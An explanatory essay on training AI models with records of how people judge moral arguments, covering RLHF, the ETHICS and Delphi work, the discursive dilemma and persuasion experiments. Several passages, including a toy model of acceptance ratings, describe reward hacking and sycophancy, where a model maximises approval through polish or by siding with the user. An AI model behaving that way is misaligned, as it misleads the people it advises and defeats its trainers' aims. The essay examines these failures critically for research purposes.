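# Training AI models on how people evaluate moral arguments instead of on their verdicts

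## Moral verdicts, moral reasons and the data a model can learn from

A language model is a computer program that learns to generate text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit its readers. Some of this further training concerns right and wrong, and most of that has relied on verdict labels. A verdict label records someone's final moral judgment of a case, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", or their final choice between two answers, without their reasons. The alternative is to train models on how people evaluate moral arguments: what considerations they raise, which ones persuade them, and which objections change their minds. A model trained this way might learn to recognise good reasons, but it might also learn to use whatever rhetoric people fall for.

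An everyday dilemma helps show the difference. Maya has spent four years writing a novel and plans to quit her job to write full time. She asks her friend Tom, who has read it, whether it is any good. Tom thinks it is weak. Should he tell her?

### How a model learns from labels

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot for advice. The usual way to train a chatbot for such questions owes a lot to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI started from an existing language model, GPT-3, hired 40 contractors to supply human judgments, and then trained the model in three steps.

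The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 varied prompts, and training made the model more likely to produce answers like theirs. For Tom's question, a contractor would write the advice that a good assistant should give.

In the second step, the contractors compared answers that the model had written, and the researchers used these comparisons, covering about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model. A reward model predicts human ratings, and its scores are then used to train another model. It gives each answer a number, *r*. If people preferred answer A to answer B, training reduces the quantity −log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. This quantity is about 0.13 when A scores two points above B and about 2.13 when A scores two points below B, in which case training pushes A's score up relative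 to B's. The formula does not include people's reasons for preferring A.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody had written or ranked answers. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring ones more likely.

The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model trained with this procedure to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in a broader sense. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last updated in November 2026, still follows the same sequence, with several newer methods for the final step.

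The weak point is the reward model, which only stands in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the score that training rewards without improving what the score was meant to measure. If contractors tend to pick the warmer of two replies to Tom, a model can raise its score by adding warmth, whether or not the advice gets better. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he meant. Ouyang and colleagues tried to limit reward hacking by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version.

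### Two attempts to teach verdicts

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues is better known for ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with more than 130,000 examples. Four of its five parts draw on the ideas of justice, duty, virtue and well-being from moral philosophy. In the fifth, which covers common sense, a narrator describes something they did, and the model has to predict whether people would find it clearly wrong.

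Paid crowdworkers wrote and labelled the short scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filtering makes the labels clean, but it would probably exclude a case like Tom's. The researchers separately collected about 1,000 contested cases to test whether a model's uncertainty would distinguish them from the clear ones. The best model scored 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

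In 2020 the strongest model averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder version, from which the researchers had removed examples that a model could solve through superficial cues. Scores have since risen a great deal. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports 91.4% accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with no worked examples in the prompt. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the justice, duty and virtue scores in the 2020 average counted a group of related items as correct only if the model got every item right.

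The Allen Institute for AI made a more ambitious attempt with Delphi, released in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations, some of them from ETHICS (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). A user typed in a situation and got back a short verdict. Killing a bear was "wrong", killing a bear to save a child was "okay", and killing a bear to please a child was "wrong". On cases held back from training, Delphi matched the crowd's label 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The public sent its online demo more than four million queries.

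In 1951 John Rawls proposed that a philosopher could look for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases, and the Delphi team saw their system as a large-scale version of this. Rawls later added that general principles must also correct the judgments, since people share prejudices. In the project's final account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) accept that Delphi covers only the first step, finding patterns in judgments. The failures they list include trouble with queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". When the team tested about 8,000 statements that various groups of people have various human rights, Delphi denied 1.3% of them. The rate fell to 0.2% when the statements read that people *should* have the right.

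In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard questionnaires from moral psychology. As one might expect from a system that predicts a crowd's judgments, Delphi's answers tended to follow the outlook of the groups that had supplied its labels, who were largely young, English-speaking North Americans.

### Does predicting verdicts amount to moral judgment?

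One reason for doubt is that rewording a scenario can change a model's verdict. In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, researchers at the AI company Imbue found a way of prompting GPT-3 that beat the average human labeler on part of the ETHICS benchmark, then flipped the model's answers by making small changes to the scenarios. Imbue's own summary, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, adds that people made more errors than the model did, but for different reasons, such as clicking the wrong button.

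Later models are less easily swayed by trivial edits. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, altered versions of 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. Removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were simply asked the same question again (4 to 13%). Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and found the core conflict intact in every one, although changing the narrator can remove hints that a human reader would also use. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

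Models can also make the opposite mistake, giving nearly the same rating to two morally different situations when the wording barely changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves with ratings of someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 3.70 to 3.81.

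A second objection would hold even if verdicts never flipped. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. It would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. The analogy is a good one, but ethics has no answer key as settled as arithmetic's, which is why the Delphi team turned to people's judgments. People's conclusions are a kind of evidence, but a dataset that records only conclusions loses a lot of information.

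Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that societies form moral views through debate and dissent, and that an average of the opinions held at one moment cannot replace that process. They also reject the defence that Delphi only describes what people think, because answering users' questions with verdicts such as "it's wrong" is telling them what to do.

Tests of moral competence in language models still focus mainly on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers with such tests and found that models were asked for verdicts in all but one, and for justifications as well in 48%.

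### Three records of how people reason

Suppose 100 people consider Tom's question and 62 of them think he should tell Maya the truth. Some of the 62 believe that lying to a friend is always wrong. Others think a kind lie would be fine if Maya wrote only for fun, but that Tom should tell her the truth because she plans to quit her job. Both groups get the same verdict label, even though they would disagree if Maya wrote only for fun. Three kinds of data would preserve more of the 62 people's reasoning.

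A **deliberation trace** is a record of how a person or group moved from first opinions through reasons and objections to a considered view. One participant might first think that Tom should praise the book because Maya has worked so hard on it. Then she notices that Maya is about to give up her salary based on his answer. Someone objects that Tom isn't an editor and could be wrong. The participant concludes that he should be honest before Maya resigns, admit the limits of his taste, and suggest a professional reader. A label would record only "tell her", while the trace also includes the consideration that changed the participant's mind and the objection that softened her conclusion.

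**Argument-acceptance data** record whether, or how strongly, people accept, reject or are moved by a given argument. A researcher might show people a single sentence, such as "Maya is about to stake her income on the answer, so she should hear what Tom really thinks", and ask them to rate it, or ask for their view of the case before and after they read the sentence. Each record concerns one reason, and people can accept a reason without accepting its conclusion. Someone who thinks Tom should keep quiet may still agree that the risk to Maya's income matters.

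ETHICS already contains something close to this, because two of its sections label reasons. In an example from the duty section, one character asks another to walk the dog and gets an excuse. Crowdworkers treated "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" as a reasonable excuse and "the neighbors don't walk their dog" as an unreasonable one. The justice section does the same with reasons for treating someone differently. But the researchers again discarded the items on which people disagreed, and those items would matter most in a case like Tom's.

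In a **judged debate**, two sides (people or models) argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who argued better. One side claims that Maya deserves the truth. The other replies that Tom's opinion of one manuscript is weak evidence about a career, and the first side has to respond. Ratings of single arguments leave out this exchange, which may show that a claim that sounded strong alone is easy to rebut. The judge's decision is still a kind of verdict, but on how well each side argued.

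Developers can use all three kinds of data in the training steps described above. A model can imitate deliberation traces during supervised fine-tuning. Acceptance ratings can train a reward model, and a judge's decisions can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers can also use process supervision, which means giving feedback on each step of a model's reasoning instead of only on its final answer.

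Advocates of such data have two hopes, the first being that models will behave better in new cases. Suppose Tom's cousin wants to remortgage a house to open a restaurant, and the food is mediocre. A model that has learned only that Tom should tell Maya the truth about her novel may or may not give sensible advice about the cousin. If it has learned that honesty matters more when someone is about to take a large and costly step, it can apply that reason to the cousin's plan.

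The other hope is that training would depend less on contested verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues point out that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct verdict to use as a label. But people who disagree about what Tom should do may agree that Maya's salary is relevant and that Tom's wish to get the conversation over with is a poor reason. A developer could train on that agreement without taking a side on what Tom should do.

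The main worry is that people may accept an argument for reasons other than its quality. Argument quality is how well an argument supports its conclusion, while convincingness is how far it moves or satisfies its audience, for whatever reason. Ratings and judges' votes measure convincingness directly, but they measure quality only to the extent that the audience can recognize it. People have some degree of rhetorical susceptibility, a tendency to accept arguments because of their wording, confidence, length, order or source rather than their content. A reward model trained on people's reactions would learn that tendency along with their good judgment, and reinforcement learning would then select for answers that exploit it.

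Existing models already respond to cues of this sort. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" led models to blame the narrator more. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) used the justice items from ETHICS and found that, under induced negative emotion, models rated unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in 4 to 20% of groups, depending on the model. In Tom's case the tempting argument might be "Real friends don't lie". It is short and confident, and many people would approve of it, but it doesn't address whether Tom's opinion of a novel is worth a career. A model rewarded for approval would learn to write more sentences like it.

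## What reasons can show that verdicts cannot: the theoretical case and its limits

### Several rules can fit the same verdicts

Suppose a training set has 100 moral cases. In 50 of them someone tells a lie that hurts another person, and people label the act wrong. In the other 50 nobody lies and nobody gets hurt, and people label the act acceptable. A model could match all 100 labels with any of four rules: an act is wrong if it deceives, wrong if it harms, wrong only if it does both, or wrong if it does either. Philosophers would say that the verdicts underdetermine the reasons, because more than one set of reasons fits all of them. All four rules would still fit if the set had another 10,000 cases of the same two kinds.

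Suppose a model gives each act the score *a* × deception + *b* × harm − 2, where deception and harm equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and predicts "wrong" when the score is above zero. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 0, harmful lies score 2 and the innocent cases score −2. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 4, all 100 scores stay the same, but a harmless lie scores −2 instead of 2. Many training methods favour small weights, which here would mean setting both *a* and *b* to 2. A harmless lie then scores exactly zero, which favours neither verdict.

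Priya tells her grandmother that she loves a hand-knitted scarf, though she finds it ugly. Her grandmother is delighted and never learns the truth. A researcher shows people this argument: "What makes lying wrong is the damage it does, and this lie did none, so Priya did nothing wrong." If people accept it, that is evidence for a large *b* and a small *a*. If they reject it and accept "Her grandmother trusted her to be honest, and Priya betrayed that trust even though nobody got hurt", that is evidence for a small *b* and a large *a*.

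A plain verdict on the scarf would provide some of the same information. The label "acceptable" eliminates two of the four rules, but it leaves both "harmful acts are wrong" and "acts that deceive and harm are wrong". The accepted argument favours the first of these because it identifies harm as what matters. Arguments become more useful as the number of relevant features grows. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and a collection of everyday cases will miss many of these combinations because features such as lying and harm often occur together. An argument can address a feature directly, without anyone having to find a case for every combination.

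This advantage depends on what acceptance means, because people can accept a reason that had no part in their verdict. Someone who labelled the 50 lies wrong out of a dislike of deception may still agree with the sentence about damage because it sounds sensible. For a psychologist who wants to explain the verdicts, that agreement is an error in the data, but a developer who wants a model to give good advice might prefer the reason people endorse to the reaction that produced their label. Even then, people often accept a general claim without thinking through what follows from it. Many who agree about the scarf would object to a doctor hiding an untreatable illness from a patient, even if the patient felt better for not knowing.

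### Teaching an agent a duty and the fact behind it

A correction can include a reason along with the verdict. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns from such corrections. The agent is much simpler than a chatbot. It is a reinforcement learning program that moves around a grid and has to carry a package across a narrow bridge between two shores as fast as it can. People wander about, sometimes fall into the water, and drown after a while if nobody pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls in too.

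The agent stores its moral knowledge as default rules, which link a fact to a duty and hold unless a higher-ranked rule overrides them. Baum and colleagues took this logic from the philosopher John Horty. One rule might be "if someone is on the bridge, wait", and another "if someone is drowning, rescue them". At each step the agent checks which facts are present, using a vocabulary that its designers supply, and works out which duties follow. If no single move satisfies all of those duties, the agent follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks at random if it has no ranking. It then blocks every move that would violate the selected duty and chooses among the rest.

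The agent starts with no rules and gets them from a moral judge, which can be a person or a program. When the agent breaks a duty, the judge returns the duty it should have followed and the fact that grounds that duty. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it lacks it, and ranks that rule above the ones it had just acted on.

Suppose one person is drowning while another stands on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent has a rule for rescuing and a rule for waiting but no ranking between them, and by chance it chooses to wait. The judge returns "rescue" and "someone is drowning". Since the agent already has that rule, it only needs to rank rescuing above waiting. From then on it will go to the rescue whenever the same two duties conflict, wherever the people happen to be. A bare verdict of "wrong" would not have shown whether waiting was wrong because of the drowning person or because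 of the late package.

Baum and colleagues distinguish acting on the reasons an agent has from acting on the reasons that really apply. The design ensures only the first, so an agent with a foolish judge would learn foolish reasons and follow them as reliably as good ones.

Dargasz (2025) built a first working version in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The judge was a hard-coded program that ranked rescuing above not pushing. After training, the agent delivered its package in all 1,000 test runs. Someone fell into the water in 631 of these runs, and the agent rescued them every time. Its two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and in all 44 it pushed a person off the bridge on its way to the rescue.

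For comparison, Dargasz trained a rival agent on a single numerical reward that combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing. It also made every delivery. It carried out all 874 of the rescues that its runs called for, and it never pushed anyone. The rival had learned that a drowning person could survive one more time step, so it let the person on the bridge move on first. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there for them. (The number of rescues differs because the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell.)

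On these figures the rival is clearly the better agent. Dargasz replies that the rival's training had fitted it to quirks of one small world, which a robot could not count on elsewhere. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in, the rival managed only 61 rescues in 791 runs that called for one. The reason-based agent also did badly, with 99 in 396. Its reasons carried over to the new situation, since it still ranked its duties correctly, but its skill in acting on them did not, and it kept heading for the old spot. Retraining the part that handles rescues solved the problem, while the rival needed a newly calculated reward and complete retraining.

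Another test exposed a weakness in the agent's reasons. Dargasz started 1,000 runs in the middle of the conflict, with a 30% chance at every step that the drowning person would die and a 50% chance that a collision would knock the other person into the water. The agent completed its rescue in 413 runs and pushed someone off the bridge in 450. The odds of success could not affect its choice because its rules mention only that someone is drowning or that someone is on the bridge. Dargasz treats this as a limitation to fix. The strength of ordinary moral reasons varies with the circumstances, and a fixed ranking leaves that out.

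The agent and its judge could also agree on a duty but disagree about what it required. The judge counted any step onto an occupied bridge as a violation of the duty not to push people, while the agent had learned only to avoid actual collisions. The duty was consistent with both policies, much as the 100 verdicts above were consistent with several rules.

Human judges would bring further problems. If one ranks rescue above waiting and another does the reverse, the agent's update procedure will place each rule above the other, leaving no consistent ranking. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and warns against treating public opinion as the authority on sound reasons. In the experiments, a program with a fixed list of reasons did all the judging, and persuasive wording could not have influenced it. The experiments show that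 an agent can learn from good reasons once someone supplies them, but not whether people's reactions to arguments would supply good ones.

### When a majority accepts the reasons but rejects the conclusion

A training set normally pools many people's views, and pooled reasons can contradict pooled verdicts even if each person is consistent. Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe consider whether Tom should tell Maya that her novel is weak. They agree that he should if and only if he is a good enough judge of fiction and she would want the truth now.

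| | Tom is a good enough judge | Maya would want the truth now | Tom should tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model trained on their verdicts would learn that Tom should keep quiet, while a model trained on the reasons they accept would learn both premises and conclude that he should speak. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma.

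No way of counting votes removes the dilemma entirely. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) present it as one instance of an impossibility theorem they proved in 2002. Suppose three or more people have to judge several logically connected claims. We might want a procedure that allows any combination of individual views, counts everyone equally, applies the same voting rule to each claim, settles every claim and never produces contradictory results. The theorem shows that no procedure can do all of this.

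*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (Christian List, 2006) compares two ways to resolve the discursive dilemma. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes on the conclusion and members' reasons stay private. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. Training on verdict labels resembles the conclusion-based procedure, and training on accepted reasons resembles the premise-based one.

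The two procedures could disagree often. Suppose 60% of a large population accepts each of two premises, and accepting one has no bearing on accepting the other. Then only 36% accept both, so the conclusion is rejected even though a majority accepts each premise. List shows that with two premises a clash becomes almost certain in a large group whenever each person's chance of accepting each premise lies between 50% and about 71%. If every combination of individual opinions is equally likely, the clash happens about a quarter of the time in large groups. Another way of modelling ignorance about people's opinions gives one in eight. None of these figures measures how often real moral opinions clash in this way, but they are a reason to take the problem seriously.

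The case for trusting the premises comes from an old result about juries. If each person has a better than even chance of being right, and people judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. List imagines people who are right about each of two premises 65% of the time. When both premises are true, such a person has only a 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% chance of accepting both, and therefore the conclusion. A large group voting on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it, wrongly. If the group votes on the premises instead, it will almost certainly get the conclusion right.

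Sometimes people judge the conclusion better than the premises. List's example is a panel of experts assessing a space shuttle. Each expert may have a good chance of noticing that something is wrong but a poor chance of naming the faulty part. If they vote part by part, every part passes, and the panel approves a dangerous shuttle. Many moral judgments may be like this. People can recognize that a deal is exploitative but give different and rather poor explanations of why.

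There is also a political argument for leaving reasons out. List describes three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Each reason would lose a vote two to one, although support for the policy is unanimous. People may likewise agree that everyone has inalienable rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from. A model that drew its conclusions only from reasons with majority support could lose a commitment that nearly everyone shares. The argument for including reasons is that a majority can vote out of passing passion, and people expect anyone who makes decisions for others to give consistent reasons. A chatbot that advises millions of people will often have to explain its advice, so it cannot keep its reasons private as a voter can.

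The jury argument has two limits as a defense of training on reasons. The first is that List applies it to matters of fact, and people disagree about whether moral premises are true or false in the same sense. The second is that if each person is more likely than not to be wrong about a premise, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to get it wrong. An argument that misleads most of its readers in the same way creates this situation, and collecting more ratings would then increase confidence in the error.

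Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, tried something close to a premise-based procedure on real disagreements. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read the comments on 600 contentious posts from r/AmItheAsshole. For each comment, the model recorded whether the commenter thought the narrator had done harm, had intended it, had shown empathy and had apologized. It also rated the comment's reasoning on five scales. A solver then found the set of four answers that contradicted the least total weight of comments. Because the method places no constraints between the four questions, this amounts to a weighted vote on each one. A comment's weight ranges from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment can outvote 24 of the worst.

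A fixed set of rules turned the four answers into a verdict. For instance, a narrator who did harm on purpose was in the wrong, and one who did harm by accident and apologized was not. The new verdict differed from Reddit's in 372 of the 600 cases (62%), usually changing from innocent to guilty. Three reviewers judged 50 of the posts without seeing either verdict, and they agreed with the new verdicts 86% of the time.

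That is some evidence that collecting reasons can improve on counting votes, but it does not isolate the effect of the reasons. Reddit takes its verdict from the single most upvoted comment, which may not reflect a majority of commenters, so the 372 changes cannot all be counted as discursive dilemmas. Munir and colleagues wrote the rules that linked the answers to the verdicts. The commenters never voted on those rules, and people may well disagree with them. The greater strictness could come from the rules, the quality weights or the comments. People who checked the model's reading of 400 comments found it sound in 81% of them.

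Pooling verdicts can also go wrong when it discards the circumstances in which people made them. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that many methods for combining moral preferences can violate the weak Pareto principle, a very mild condition under which the group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the combined group. It proposes structured dialogues and argumentation as a source of richer information. This supports collecting more than verdicts, though recording the circumstances might fix part of the problem without any arguments.

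Neither reasons nor verdicts seem to deserve automatic priority. In Rawls's later view, when a principle and a judgment conflict, people should revise whichever they have less confidence in, until the two fit together. He called this state reflective equilibrium. Suppose Alice, Ben and Chloe saw the table above. They could use the premises to correct the conclusion, or the reverse. Ben might learn that Maya has asked three other friends for blunt criticism, and change his mind about what she wants. Alice might notice that "good enough judge" means something stricter when a salary depends on it, and give up that premise.

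A model could learn from these corrections if the data recorded them, so there is reason to collect deliberation traces as well as ratings of separate arguments. Discussion can also help a group that never reaches agreement. List notes that if its members come to disagree along a single dimension, their majority judgments become consistent with one another.

People who reflect on their moral views may not all reach the same conclusions. The forum post *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* divides the hope that they will into questions that psychologists could study. Can arguments whose premises people endorse lead them to radically different moral views that they are happy with? Could one series of arguments bring everybody to the same view? If so, could other arguments lead people to differing views that satisfy them equally? The post leaves these questions open. A commenter doubts even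 the first possibility, arguing that people mostly reason after the fact and that changes of mind often fade within days.

If people would accept arguments leading to quite different moral views, training data on which arguments they accept cannot show which view is right. Whoever chooses the arguments or their order would also have a large influence on the result of training. A developer might then have to present the arguments in many orders and keep only the conclusions that people reach regardless of order.

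### Why training can favour polish over quality

So far the main assumption has been that an accepted argument is usually a decent one. A simple model shows how that can be true of the data a developer collects and stop being true once a model trains on them. Suppose that people's acceptance of an argument is a weighted sum of its quality, its rhetorical polish and their prior agreement with its conclusion:

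acceptance = 1.0 × quality + 0.5 × polish + 0.5 × prior agreement

Polish covers confident tone, pleasing rhythm, a memorable phrase and anything else that wins people over without supporting the conclusion. The weights are invented, and chosen to give the audience generous credit for its judgment, so each point of quality counts twice as much as a point of polish.

Finding a better reason is usually harder than improving a sentence. Say that one unit of effort buys either 0.2 points of quality or 1.0 point of polish. A unit spent on quality then raises acceptance by 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2, and a unit spent on polish raises it by 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is what a writer can get for ten units:

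| Effort | Quality gained | Polish gained | Acceptance gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on quality | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Half on each | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| All on polish | 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Training that rewards acceptance will push a model towards the bottom row. The audience in this example cares more about quality than about polish, but it gets only polish because polish is so much easier to produce. A developer might not expect this, because quality and polish may well go together when people write their own arguments, since a careful thinker is often a careful writer. A reward model could then predict quality quite accurately on the arguments it learned from, but lose that accuracy when another model starts to optimize for its score.

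A model can gain acceptance with even less effort by exploiting prior agreement. Suppose prior agreement runs from −1, for an audience that firmly rejects the conclusion, to 1, for an audience that already holds it. A model that switches to the audience's side gains 1.0 in acceptance, as much as from five units of effort on quality. In conversation this is sycophancy, a tendency to side with or flatter the user regardless of the merits.

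The bottom row is too pessimistic in one respect, because polish probably has diminishing returns. Suppose each further unit of polish adds 20% less acceptance than the one before: 0.5, then 0.4, 0.32, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. The fifth unit adds slightly more than the 0.2 available from quality, and the sixth adds less. Someone with ten units would then put five into polish and five into quality. Acceptance can therefore reward real improvements in reasoning, but only once more polish would add less than quality does. That may take a long time if a model keeps finding new kinds of polish.

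A developer can try to reduce the weight on polish by having an editor or another model rewrite all the arguments in the same plain style and at the same length before raters see them. In the original example, once the weight on polish drops below 0.2, effort put into quality raises the score more than effort put into polish. A developer can also offset prior agreement by using raters who disagree about the conclusion. If half of them score −1 on agreement and half score 1, the average is zero, and the model gains nothing by switching sides.

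A developer can only control for the cues they know about. If they remove confidence and length but miss another trick that has a weight of 0.3 and takes just as little effort, the model will learn that trick. In ethics it is also hard to say where wording ends and content begins. A plain rewrite of Priya's case could call her remark a lie, a white lie or a kindness, and each supports a different conclusion.

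Better raters could also make effort on quality pay off more than effort on polish. If experts give quality a weight of 2.0 and polish a weight of 0.3, a unit of effort raises the score by 0.4 when spent on quality and by 0.3 when spent on polish. This hope depends on the common claim that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. But choosing better raters requires some independent way to recognize good judgment. Munir and colleagues face the same difficulty when they use a language model to rate the comments, because the kinds of reasoning the model tends to rate highly partly determine which comments count.

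The developer can also test for the problem directly. One way is to rewrite an argument in several styles without changing its reasons. A good reward model should give all the versions similar scores. Another is to keep the style but damage the reasoning, for instance by deleting a necessary premise, which should lower the score considerably. These tests can reveal that a model has learned to reward polish, but they don't fix it. The second test also needs people who can reliably tell that the damaged argument is worse.

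Training a model to spot misleading arguments is easiest in subjects such as mathematics, programming and forecasting, where the answer eventually becomes clear. A developer might train it there and hope that the skill carries over to ethics. But the skill may not transfer, because philosophy lacks such settled answers and people disagree about which of its arguments are good and which are manipulative. Philosophy may also have its own forms of deception that never come up in mathematics or programming, and it may involve abilities that these subjects don't exercise.

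The reply is that human philosophy seems to rest on this kind of transfer. Evolution selected our ancestors for practical success, and the resulting abilities made people far better at philosophy than chimpanzees. Anyone who expects more intelligent people to do better philosophy relies on a similar connection. The alternatives look no safer, since a model that simply imitates human arguments, or writes whatever people find convincing, will inherit human weaknesses.

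This makes some transfer plausible, but probably more for some skills than others. A model that learns to notice when a word changes meaning halfway through an argument in mathematics or law should be able to notice this in ethics too. It is less clear that any amount of practice with forecasts would teach it how to weigh a friend's trust against a friend's salary.

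## Experiments on how people judge moral arguments

Psychologists' experiments suggest that a single rating of a moral argument combines three effects. People respond to the argument's strength, favour arguments for views they already hold, and respond to presentation (order, wording, length and source). A model that learned to rate moral arguments exactly as people do might therefore not have learned to recognise good reasons.

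### Strong and weak arguments about the same act

Several of these experiments use a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made famous in 2001. Julie and Mark are brother and sister, on holiday from college, and one night they decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people say Julie and Mark did something wrong.

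In 2012 the psychologists Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of a brother and sister in this situation. Some answered straight away, and others had time to reflect first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had time to reflect. A developer would welcome this result, because it would mean a short pause brings ratings closer to argument quality.

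Later attempts have not reproduced this result. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two repetitions with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to think. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made any detectable difference. Among 717, the strong argument did very slightly better, and extra time did not increase its advantage. A public atlas of replications, FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two more failures. At least one concerned another experiment in the 2012 paper, in which puzzles that reward careful thought had made people's answers to moral dilemmas more utilitarian.

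The failures are hard to interpret because the researchers decided which argument was strong. If readers treat two arguments alike, they may be missing a real difference, or the difference may be smaller than the researchers thought. The 2012 experiment used an evolutionary debunking argument, which is meant to discredit a moral reaction by explaining how it evolved. Philosophers disagree about how much such arguments prove, so a reader who isn't persuaded by one has not necessarily made a mistake. It is also unusually hard to change anyone's mind about incest.

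### Arguments that raise donations

Experiments on charity use an easier subject and measure donations, which cost people money. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recounts in Nautilus that he and two colleagues failed in several early attempts to write arguments that would make people donate more. People who read moving stories about children rescued by charity donated more than people who read part of a physics textbook, but people who read the arguments did not.

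In 2020 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran a contest for an argument that would persuade people to donate to charity. They excluded stories, pictures, vivid descriptions and mentions of real people. They received 90 entries and tested 20. Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote the winning entry, in which they pointed out that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind and asked readers what they would give to save their own child's sight.

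Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues then ran larger experiments, reported in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, a preprint circulating by 2025. In the first, 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising arguments, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give away. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more.

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found a similar effect for one argument. They offered American adults a chance to win $100 and asked how much of it they would donate. People who read a version of Singer's comparison between distant poverty and a child drowning in a pond pledged $41.83 on average, compared with $35.66 for people who read nothing. People who saw an emotional appeal with a photo of a single child pledged $45.51, which was not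 significantly more than the argument group. The argument's effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the effect's direction. The analysis included 975 participants across five conditions after exclusions.

Arguments can influence people, at least a little. But these experiments compared an argument with a control text or with nothing. None compared a sound argument with a copy that had a flaw in its reasoning, which would show whether people respond to an argument's quality.

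The preprint's second experiment comes closer, because it tested all 90 contest entries on 8,982 people, each of whom read one. The researchers had coded every argument for 20 features. In *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), Schwitzgebel gave preliminary averages for arguments with and without each one:

| Feature of the argument | Average gift with it | Average gift without it |
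|---|---|---|
| Mentions children | $3.76 | $3.26 |
| Notes how much a dollar does for a poor recipient | $3.65 | $3.25 |
| Cites the views of experts | $3.47 | $3.39 |
| Answers specific objections | $3.29 | $3.45 |
| Appeals to the reader's self-interest | $3.22 | $3.49 |

Some of this looks like good judgment. Readers responded to the point that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which is a real reason to give it away. But answering objections, which philosophy teachers would reward, did not help and may have hurt.

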